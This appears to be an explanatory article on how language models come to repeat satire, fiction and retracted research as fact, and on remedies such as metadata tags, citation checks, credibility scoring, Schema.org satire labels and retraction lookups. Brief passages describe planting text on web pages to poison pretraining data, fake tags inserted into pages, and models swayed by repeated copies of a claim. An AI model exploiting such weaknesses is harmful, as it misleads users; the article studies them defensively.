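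The random codes did as well as real domains, so a tag only has to show which documents belong together. The Onion's pages could therefore form a recognisable group under any shared label. But the copy of its rocks article on ResFrac's site would be grouped with pages about geological software, and a Reddit joke would have the same tag as sincere advice on Reddit.

A developer can also put a domain in front of a question. On one test of common sense, a MeCo model scored 60.9% with the domain of factmonster.com, a trivia site, 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no domain. The model had evidently linked the domains to different kinds of answer. But none of these tests checked whether the model repeated satire as fact.

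The cooldown may undo some of the separation if it includes satirical pages without their domains, because the model then has to predict the jokes without a tag identifying their source. A developer could avoid this by leaving satire out of the cooldown or by keeping the tags on satirical pages throughout.

### Later results on metadata

Newer studies have found benefits under narrower conditions. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi trained models with 1.5 billion weights. A model given full web addresses scored as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored almost the same. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data and tests. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training, but they effectively steered what the model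 wrote, which matters more for genre.

In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that detailed labels describing a page's subject and format reduced the amount of training data a model needed, while broad categories did not. A plain "satire" tag is very broad, so it probably wouldn't reduce the data needed either. They also tried putting labels after the text and training the model to predict them, which reduced the data needed by about a fifth with some labels. For satire, this would also give the model practice at recognising the genre from the wording.

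Placing a label before training text may make a model worse at inferring the same information from short texts without labels. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars and put tags in front of half of them to show which rules applied. They then tested models without tags. Given the first five symbols of a string, a model that had never seen tags completed it correctly 81% of the time, while a model trained with all five tags never did. Given 50 symbols, the two did about equally well. The tagged model had apparently relied on the tags and learned less about how to infer the rules from a short extract.

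Artificial grammars differ greatly from journalism, but the result is relevant because users' questions are short and a retrieval system may supply only a paragraph. A model trained with genre tags might become worse at recognising an unlabelled joke from only a few sentences. Developers would need to test for this before adopting the tags.

Tags are most useful when the prompt also includes one. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news with or without the web address, country and continent in front. They then asked questions whose correct answers differ by country, such as when the school year starts, and named a place in the prompt. They checked whether the model's preference moved towards the right answer for each of two places. With three billion weights, the preference moved correctly for 24.1% of pairs after training with metadata and 21.4% after training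 without it. Most of the ability therefore came from naming the place in the prompt, and the tags in training added a little. The web address alone provided most of the benefit in predicting regional text.

Satire poses a similar problem. A model may have learned both "none" and the satirical "at least one a day" as answers to how many rocks a person should eat. A tag in the prompt could help it give the first answer. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest trying publication dates and source types as tags, and advise developers to keep this information when preparing text.

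At least one large released model was trained with such tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training example with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. The model first learned to predict both this line and the text, and later only the text. The examples of content type are code, book, paper and web. These categories are too coarse to identify fiction or retractions, because "book" covers both novels and histories, and "paper" covers both retracted and sound research.

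### Teaching a model to name the document

A tag in front of a document may affect what a model learns even if the model never mentions the tag. Source-aware training aims to teach a model attribution, which means linking a statement to the document the model learned it from.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues created 100,000 documents, each with an identifier and a few facts about two to four invented people. One document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on all the documents with their identifiers. Then they trained it to answer questions and cite the identifier, using only half of the documents. They tested it on the other half, which it had been trained on but not trained to cite.

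The model got 88.8% of the answers in this half right. When its answer was right, its first choice of identifier was correct 47.3% of the time. The system allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

Even this result required putting the identifier after every sentence. When it appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could not cite documents outside the half it had practised on. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole, so it could not identify the source of a single fact. Having the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier helped, but that makes every answer longer. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The method also needed several copies of each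 document with the sentences in different orders, and it worked less well for documents with more facts.

In these experiments, each fact appeared in only one document. Real claims appear in many documents, and an AI system may combine several claims in one sentence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, work on this problem by training a model on many restatements of the facts, so that it can cite its sources when it paraphrases or combines what it learned. They also found that citing from both memory and retrieved pages made answers more robust when the retrieved pages were poor.

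Naming a document would let another program look it up, though the name doesn't reveal that the document is a joke. Looking it up could help with retractions, because the program could check the current status of a paper that the model learned about years earlier. If the citation is right only half the time, the program will often check the wrong paper.

### Corpora that models rewrite before training

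While some researchers add source information, others have models rewrite web pages before training, which may remove genre signals from the text. This kind of rewriting became well known in 2024 through WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes how WRAP paraphrases web text in styles such as Wikipedia's or a list of questions and answers, then mixes the paraphrases with the original pages. The purpose is to help models learn more from noisy text.

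The rewriting prompts mostly concern style. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one prompt for rewriting pages in clear, coherent, well-structured English like that of Wikipedia, and another for turning their information into conversational questions and answers. As described, neither prompt includes an instruction to keep the genre, date or web address. A developer may store the address in a separate field, but the trained model learns from it only if it appears in the training text.

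Two more recent projects show the scale and variety of the practice:

- *Recycling the Web* (2025) has Llama 3.3 70B work out the purpose of a page and how to achieve it, then write an improved version. A classifier selects among the results, using popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as some of its examples of good text.
- *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares prompts, models and source texts, including prompts that turn pages into teaching material. It used the best combination to produce a corpus of 486 billion tokens.

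Asking the model about a page's purpose could protect satire, if the model identifies the purpose as amusement. But the classifier may then score a serious explanation higher than a joke. The method is also meant to keep pages that quality filters would otherwise discard, and these probably include a lot of forum humour.

If The Onion's article were rewritten in the WRAP styles, an encyclopedic version might state that geologists recommend eating at least one small rock a day. A question-and-answer version might give the same advice after the question of how many rocks a person should eat. This second version would match a user's question almost word for word and have none of the original's comic detail.

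That example is invented, and no published study appears to have measured how often rephrasing a corpus turns satire or fiction into factual prose. The evidence that this happens is indirect. Ordinary paraphrase can remove hedges, and automatic word swaps can remove jokes. Asking for encyclopedic English makes the change more likely, but some models may keep a phrase such as "in a satirical article".

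Existing measurements cover related problems. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text planted on web pages survives rewriting. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) estimates that 1.8% of real web documents contain factual errors, compared with 15.1% of synthetic documents from a smaller run and 8.7% from a larger one. The synthetic documents were made with the method from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), which generates new documents related to existing ones and so has more freedom to invent than paraphrasing does. A language model judged the documents and put about a third of them, real and synthetic, in a separate class for opinion, personal matters and unverifiable claims. A joke could count as an error or fall into that class, depending on whether the model recognised it as a joke.

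Some developers control where the facts come from. *It's All Training* (2026) ties each fact that its model should memorise to a passage in Wikipedia, and some of its training examples express uncertainty explicitly. Tying facts to passages limits how much the model that writes the text can invent. It also reduces the risk from satire, but only because the developers chose an encyclopedia as the source.

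If laundering does happen in these corpora, the new versions could teach the claim more effectively than the original. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model trained on one fixed wording of each invented biography memorised the text but could hardly use the facts to answer questions. Varied wordings solved this, and rephrasing produces them. The number of copies limits the danger, however. If 50 sites have copies of a joke and a developer makes four versions of each page, the result is 200 laundered texts. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, instilling a belief usually took thousands. Most jokes would fall well short of that, so the main concern is jokes that are widely copied.

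### Removing satire, tagging it or stating the genre in each claim

Developers have three main ways to keep satire and fiction from being treated as fact. Each requires identifying that material first.

| | Remove the text | Tag the document | State the genre in every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Little with a list of sites, more with a classifier | The same | A model must rewrite each document |
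| What the model can still learn from | No satire or fiction | The original text | An altered version |
| Effect of a mistake | Loses a sincere page | Makes the tag less reliable | Adds a false statement about the page |
| Copies on other sites | A list misses them | A list misses them | The rewriting model must recognise them |

In a corpus of a billion pages, of which a million are satirical, a classifier that catches 90% of the satire and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag 900,000 satirical pages and almost ten million sincere ones. Removing all the flagged pages would shrink the corpus by about 1%, which may be acceptable, although the removed pages would probably include many true stories that sound absurd. Tagging them all as satire would work badly, because only about 8% of the tagged pages would be satirical, and the model would learn that text under this tag is usually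 true. A list of known satirical sites would catch less satire, but the resulting tag would nearly always be right, and the experiments with random tags suggest that this reliability matters a great deal.

Removing fiction from the training data does more harm. A model trained without novels would lose much of its exposure to dialogue and narrative, and one trained without satire would probably be worse at recognising it in a retrieved page. Similarly, when Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of their news data, the model became worse at predicting text from there, and metadata did not make up for it. Removal also misses the most misleading texts, such as the Fars report, because they look like ordinary news.

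Domain tags are easy to add and keep the original text, but one domain can contain many authors. The study of planted text found 372,883 pages with comment systems in a sample of Common Crawl, and 84,429 of them let people post without an account. A joke or hoax in those comments would get the site's tag. People who knew the tag format could also put fake tags in their own pages, so developers would have to remove them from the text.

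Stating the genre in each claim restores Lewis's prefix: "In a satirical Onion article, geologists recommend eating a rock a day." The label then survives if a developer splits the document or a later system extracts one sentence. Khalifa and colleagues' results support repeating the label, since their model needed the identifier beside each fact. But this is untested for genre, and the weak effect of Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers is a reason for caution. Labelling every claim also takes the most computation of any option. Gao and colleagues needed about 1,500 hours of GPU time just to write a topic of two or three words for each document, roughly as much as they needed to train their 1.6-billion-weight model. Full rewriting would need far more. Adding "in the novel" to every sentence would also make a novel much less useful as an example of how novels are written.

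The options can be combined. The easiest precaution is to keep known satirical sites and fiction in the corpus with accurate tags, but not rephrase them. Developers could reserve explicit restatements for the few jokes and hoaxes that have spread to many sites. Retracted papers are easier to find because databases list most of them, but a tag would not show a retraction made after the paper was tagged.

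## Citations, labels and retraction checks when a model answers

A tag that developers add during training has no effect on a page that a system fetches when someone asks a question. The most familiar method that deals with the answer itself is the citation, which links a statement to a page that supports it. An answer can mislead even when its citation is accurate, because the page may make the claim as a joke. This happened with the AI Overview about eating rocks, which Google said "faithfully linked" to one of the few websites that addressed the question.

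### How a joke passes the test of attribution

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines attribution formally. The system has to supply a statement s and a passage P from a collection such as the web. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". The listener first uses the conversation to fill in what s leaves out, so that "he was 25 years old" becomes a full sentence about George Harrison's age when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. P doesn't have to contain the number 25, since the listener can work it out from Harrison's date of birth and the release date.

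Automatic tests usually replace the listener with a program that checks whether P entails s, meaning that s must be true if P is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) describes a series of benchmarks that treat entailment as the central question about citations.

The main paragraph of The Onion's joke, as copied in ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), passes these checks easily. Google cited that copy.

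| Statement in the answer | Does "According to P, s" hold? | Can the answer state it as fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Geologists at UC Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day | Yes | No |
| Rocks are an important source of vitamins and minerals | Yes | No |
| Geologists recommend eating boulders | No | No |
| The Onion joked that geologists recommend eating rocks | Only if P includes the note below the article | Yes |

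The last row depends on a note that ResFrac added in May 2024 to welcome "our AI visitors" and thank The Onion for the amusing content. The note is a clear genre signal, but a system that retrieves only the page's main paragraph won't pass it to the model.

"According to P" works like Lewis's prefix "In fiction F". The test checks the statement with the prefix, but the system then prints it without one.

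Rashkin and colleagues did not overlook this. They left the quality of the source to other measures and assumed that a real system might select its sources for trustworthiness. The gap opens when a developer treats a good attribution score as enough. To close it, an answer should state s as fact on the strength of P only if three conditions hold:

1. According to P, s.
2. The author of P asserted s literally.
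3. Neither the author nor the publisher has withdrawn s by the time of the answer.

Satire fails the second condition and a retracted finding fails the third, so an answer that uses either needs a prefix such as "in a satirical article". The conditions don't guarantee truth, because a skilful hoax or an honest mistake meets all of them until someone exposes or corrects it. The conditions also require information that P often lacks, so the system has to find it elsewhere.

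### How often citations support the answer

Many systems don't reliably meet even the first condition. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page. It then checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. Six of the results were:

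| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models now have successors. The scores may also be somewhat harsh, because the program treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some that may have been unrelated to the link.

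The cited pages also supported a smaller share of the models' claims as the models searched more. With at most two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, but with up to 150 calls they supported only 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read. Such mixing can separate a joke from its source, as when Gemini credited a comedian's material on Elon Musk to a video that contained none of it.

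Other audits give quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers by three models. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and the rest pointed to the wrong paper. The questions and the strictness of the judges probably explain as much of the variation between audits as the models do.

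None of these scores would fall if a system cited satire. The rocks answer would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, including "Fact Check", which compares the claim only with the cited page. A developer could therefore raise support from 50% to 100% without changing how often the system presents jokes as fact. Better citations would still help a reader who opens the link and recognises The Onion.

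### Citations to pages that a model wrote

The cited page may itself be a rewrite. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different cited pages, extracted text from 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

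The true share may be higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts in a preliminary test, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, about 23% of them were AI-generated:

16% ÷ 0.69 ≈ 23%

Machine-written pages can make a claim's source hard to trace. A model that summarises one may be the second or third to rewrite the claim, and the citation leads only to the latest version. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for a statement of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none, so a reader who opened the link would not learn from the page that a model wrote it. They did not measure whether the pages were accurate, and machine-written pages can be.

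### Giving some sources more weight

A system could also rely more on trustworthy pages than on dubious ones, but early evidence suggested that models did little of this by themselves. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They counted how often the model's answer agreed with each paragraph. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference to how often the model agreed with a paragraph, or even reduced it. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question.

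The models didn't see web addresses or publication dates, so the study tested only cues in the wording. Still, the models gave relevance the most weight, which is a problem for questions that fall in data voids. For example, a satirical headline about how many rocks to eat matches a question on that subject almost perfectly.

More recent models do respond to named sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. They measured how far naming the sources moved the model's answer:

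source preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A with no sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when A comes from a government registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. In general, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations.

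These preferences don't distinguish satire from news. Schuster and colleagues gave their invented newspapers typical names ending in words such as "Herald", but a satirical site can have a similar name, such as the Betoota Advocate. A preference for institutions could make both the Onion's article and the Fars story more persuasive, because the first credits geologists at a famous university and the second comes from a news agency.

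Repetition was a more serious weakness. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's table to the user's, even though the second copy added no new source. The average shift was about 30 points. Two different users with identical tables produced a shift of 34 points, but listing both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. The repeated text influenced the models more than the number of people who agreed.

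This can make a system overconfident in a joke that has been copied. Suppose a system starts at 50% on whether Cwmbran holds the roundabout record, and one news page multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. If the system treats three copies of the April Fools' story as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and reaches 77%. The two extra copies contain no new evidence, so the probability should still be 60%.

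Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, this removed 79% of the repetition effect and kept 72.5% of the original preference for a government source. In the tests, models had to choose between short tables without step-by-step reasoning, so the gain might be smaller on real web pages.

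Other methods give the model a credibility score for each document. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trains models on passages labeled with their credibility. *CrAM* (2024) reduces the model's attention to documents with low scores. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. Both methods depend on the accuracy of the scores. If the scoring program rates ResFrac as a respectable company, the score will lead the model to give the joke more weight.

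*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead of documents. A language model turns each sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "UC Berkeley geologists, recommend, eating one small rock a day". The system then rates each fact's credibility, combines that rating with the fact's relevance to the question, and builds its answer from the facts with the best combined scores. It outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions whose sources included planted falsehoods.

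This would probably stop the answer about eating rocks, because a capable model knows that people shouldn't eat them. It might do little about "Cwmbran – has – 33 roundabouts". Reducing a sentence to a bare fact removes its tone, so the model has to judge a plausible joke without the humour. A retracted finding reduced in this way looks the same as a sound one.

Simply asking a model to judge its sources may improve its answers only slightly. In a preliminary test for *ConflictScore* (2026), this raised one model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 85.03 to 85.19.

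### Marking sarcasm or removing it

A system could preserve a genre signal by attaching a note on tone to each retrieved passage. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) tested this with sarcasm in *Emotional RAG LLMs*. They had language models sarcastically rewrite Wikipedia passages that answered factual questions. Some rewrites kept the facts, while others changed them, including the answer to the question.

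They compared a plain prompt with two alternatives. One told the model to consider the writer's intent and tagged each passage using a sarcasm detector. The other also used another model to rewrite the passages in a neutral tone. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. In the "accurate" columns, all the passages were sarcastic but true. In the "false" columns, a search system chose passages from a collection that included sarcastic ones with altered facts.

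| Model | Accurate: plain | Accurate: tags | Accurate: neutral | False: plain | False: tags | False: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4% | 46.9% | 50.7% | 41.6% | 47.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.9% | 46.4% | 52.3% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 41.3% | 42.5% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Large | 47.0% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 44.4% | 45.2% | 44.7% |

With false passages, the tags helped three of the four models, though only Llama 2 7B gained much. In *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested the neutral rewriting on the Llama models and two Qwen models. Compared with tags alone, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points when the sarcastic passages were true, but changed the average by less than half a point when some were false.

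Removing sarcasm makes a true passage easier to use, but it also deletes the main warning in a false one. A system that rewrites text neutrally would therefore routinely make the false claims in satirical articles look sincere. Tags are safer because they leave the original wording in place.

Even tags may not work well on satirical news, because the detector was trained on sarcastic Reddit comments, while The Onion writes in the deadpan style of a news agency. The models are also several generations old, and a current one might detect obvious sarcasm without a tag.

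### Labels in a page's code

Publishers know which of their articles are satire, so the most direct solution is for them to label those articles in a form that programs can read. Schema.org maintains a shared vocabulary for such labels. A site's owner can add its terms to a page's code, where ordinary readers don't see them, to identify a recipe, an event or a news article.

Brickley (2012) wrote to a public mailing list to propose a new type for satire, SatiricalArticle, after a friend shared a fake story about the American politician Mitt Romney as real. The site had a disclaimer on a separate page, but the story's code labelled it only as an "Article". Brickley immediately doubted that the new type would catch on. Satirical sites got much of their traffic from people who shared shocking stories, so a label that slowed the sharing would lose them readers.

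Schema.org now has a SatiricalArticle type, which it introduced as a pending term, open to further review. The definition, as reproduced on MetaCPAN, a site for Perl software, covers articles that are primarily satirical and "unlikely to be literally true". Publishers have little outside encouragement to use the type. The title of Google's guide for website owners, *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data*, names three types of article, but not SatiricalArticle.

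*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) introduced public data on how widely sites use each Schema.org term, with the first data coming from Google. The dataset can show how many sites use the SatiricalArticle label, but finding what share of satire carries it would require a separate count of satirical sites.

Even if every satirical publisher labelled its articles, copies would still lack the label. The label sits in the code around the article, so it disappears when someone pastes the words into another site or a program extracts only the main text. ResFrac's page would have had its own code, so a label on The Onion's original would not have carried over. A search company could compare new pages with labelled articles and extend the label to close copies. This would catch ResFrac's copy but might miss a thorough paraphrase.

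For images and videos, Schema.org instead uses *SatireOrParodyContent* as a rating that a reviewer gives to a particular use of an item, taking into account how someone published or shared it. A video reshared without the relevant context is more likely to be rated "missing context". Rating each use suits the Fars case better than a permanent label would, but someone has to review every copy.

### Looking up retractions

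Retraction is the easiest status to check, because databases already record it. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly works, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it freely available. Most journal articles have a DOI, an identifier that stays the same when someone copies the paper. A system can extract the DOI from a retrieved paper and look it up in the current data. It can then add any retraction, with its date and reason, to the model's context, so the model doesn't have to recognise the retraction from the text.

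MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* shows what happens without this step. Librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York searched for a 2021 paper that *Breast Cancer Research* had retracted on 12 May 2025. The paper claimed that the drug tamoxifen suppresses the spread of some breast cancers to the brain by acting on microglia, the brain's immune cells. PubMed and the publisher both displayed prominent warnings, and a browser extension called LibKey Nomad added one to the list of search results. Three AI research tools did less well:

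- SciSpace supplied an old PDF without a watermark. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it replied that the paper did not discuss this.
- Consensus gave no warning but linked to the publisher's page, which had one.
- Elicit gave no warning in its summary, although the full text and the PDF were both marked as retracted.

SciSpace's reply is literally correct, since a paper can't report its own later retraction. Elicit's result is more troubling because the notice was in the text but was left out of the summary. One paper can't establish an error rate, and Consensus has since added retraction data. The test does show that the result of a retraction lookup has to appear in the answer, where a hurried reader will see it.

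A lookup can fail in several other ways. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the journal version, so the system needs a record that links the two. A retrieved paragraph may have no identifier, and matching by title can confuse a paper with its retraction notice. Databases also have gaps, so it helps to check both PubMed and Retraction Watch. The hardest case is a review or news story that repeats the tamoxifen finding. Looking up its DOI or web address would show no retraction, so the system would have to trace the claim back to the retracted paper and check that paper's status.

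### Tracing an answer to training text

When a model answers from its weights, there is no retrieved page to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches a model's entire training data for phrases from its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training text. The largest model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

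The search is fast because the tool prepares an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The tool then does the following:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
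2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how well they match the question and the answer.

The process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. Users can often open a document and see its original web address, which would show them a source that the answer left out. Google's answer about eating rocks shares the words "at least one small rock per day" with The Onion's article, so a tool like this could have found the article if it was in the training data. But if the phrase appeared on 50 sites and the tool picked ten at random, The Onion's page would be among them only 20% of the time.

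The method fails on paraphrased text because it depends on exact matches. An answer that recommends "a pebble with breakfast every morning" has the same source but shares no distinctive phrase with it. The clearest measurement comes from *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which reports a test on computer code with renamed variables, a mild form of paraphrase. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

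Influence functions avoid the need for matching words. They estimate how the model's error on a particular answer would change if a training document counted slightly more:

influence of document z on answer a = −∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error, and ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase it most. H describes how ∇L changes as the weights change. A reworded joke could in principle get a high score, because the formula compares effects on the weights instead of phrases. For a model with 32 billion weights, H has about a billion trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, and they also have to run a calculation for every document. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens.

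Neither method shows whether the source was serious. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that a document caused the answer, and that users should not treat a match as a citation or evidence. A false claim may match hundreds of documents because many people copied it.

### Signatures and watermarks

Signed provenance can show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The best-known standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Publishers use it mainly for images, audio and video. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, then signs the hash together with a record of the file's origin and edits. A reader's software can check the signature and recompute the hash.

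If The Onion digitally signed its article, a reader could be certain that the article came from The Onion. But a reader who doesn't know that The Onion is satirical could still believe the article, unless the signed record also included the genre. A hoaxer can also sign a hoax, and a journal's signature on a paper remains valid after a retraction because the file hasn't changed. If a model rewrites any of these texts, the original signature doesn't cover the new text.

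A watermark in AI-written text records something narrower, that a particular model probably produced it. In one common design, the system uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then slightly favours one half. Ordinary text should contain about 50% favoured words. If n of T words are favoured, the detector calculates:

z = (n − 0.5T) ÷ √(0.25T)

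If 130 of 200 words are favoured, z is about 4.2, a score that roughly one human text in 90,000 would reach by chance. Rewriting half of the words lowers the expected number of favoured words to about 115 and z to 2.1, which about one human text in 60 would reach. Paraphrase therefore weakens a watermark much as it weakens phrase matching.

Even a strong watermark wouldn't distinguish a summary that keeps the signs of satire, fiction, retraction or source from one that drops them. A model's sentence about the advice to eat rocks has the same watermark whether or not it includes "in a satirical article".

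### One joke and one retracted finding

The table shows how each method would handle the advice to eat rocks, as it appeared on ResFrac's page before the May 2024 note, and the finding about tamoxifen. The entries are predictions based on how the methods work, because no single study has tested all of them on the same claims.

| Method | Eating one small rock a day | Tamoxifen and the spread of cancer to the brain |
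|---|---|---|
| Checking that the source supports the statement | Misses it, since the page contains the claim | Misses it, since the paper contains the claim |
| Favouring reputable types of source | Probably misses it, because of the company and the university | Misses it, since a journal ranks high |
| Scoring each fact for credibility | Probably catches it, because the advice is absurd | Probably misses it, because the finding is plausible |
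| Tagging sarcasm | Probably misses the deadpan style | Misses it |
| SatiricalArticle label | Misses the copy, unless a system links it to a labelled original | Does not apply |
| Retraction lookup | Does not apply | Catches it, given the DOI and current data |
| Tracing exact phrases | May find The Onion's page if the wording survives, but a person must recognise the joke | May find the paper, but a person must check its status |
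| Signed provenance | Identifies the publisher but not the genre | Remains valid after the retraction |
| Watermark | Misses it | Misses it |

Only the retraction lookup is dependable, and it covers only retractions. Google's limits on satire may also miss copies. Unlike the other checks, the credibility score rates the claim instead of the source, so it would miss a believable joke. The most promising combination for satire is therefore a label from the publisher and a search for copies.

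### Whether readers open the link

Several of these methods rely on the reader to open a page and notice what kind of page it is, but few people do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on about 1% of visits. At that rate, only about 1 in 100 people who read an answer based on satire would open the page that could show it was satire.

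Clicks don't show whether people read a source's name without opening the link, or whether they recognise the name. A useful experiment would give different readers the same answer with no source, with the publisher's name, with the words "a satirical site" beside the link, or with "in a satirical article" inside the sentence. Each reader would explain what the answer claimed, and the researchers would record who opened the link. The same design would work for retractions, with the notice beside the reference or in the sentence that reports the finding. Whatever the result, a label or notice inside the sentence has the advantage of staying with it when someone copies the sentence.
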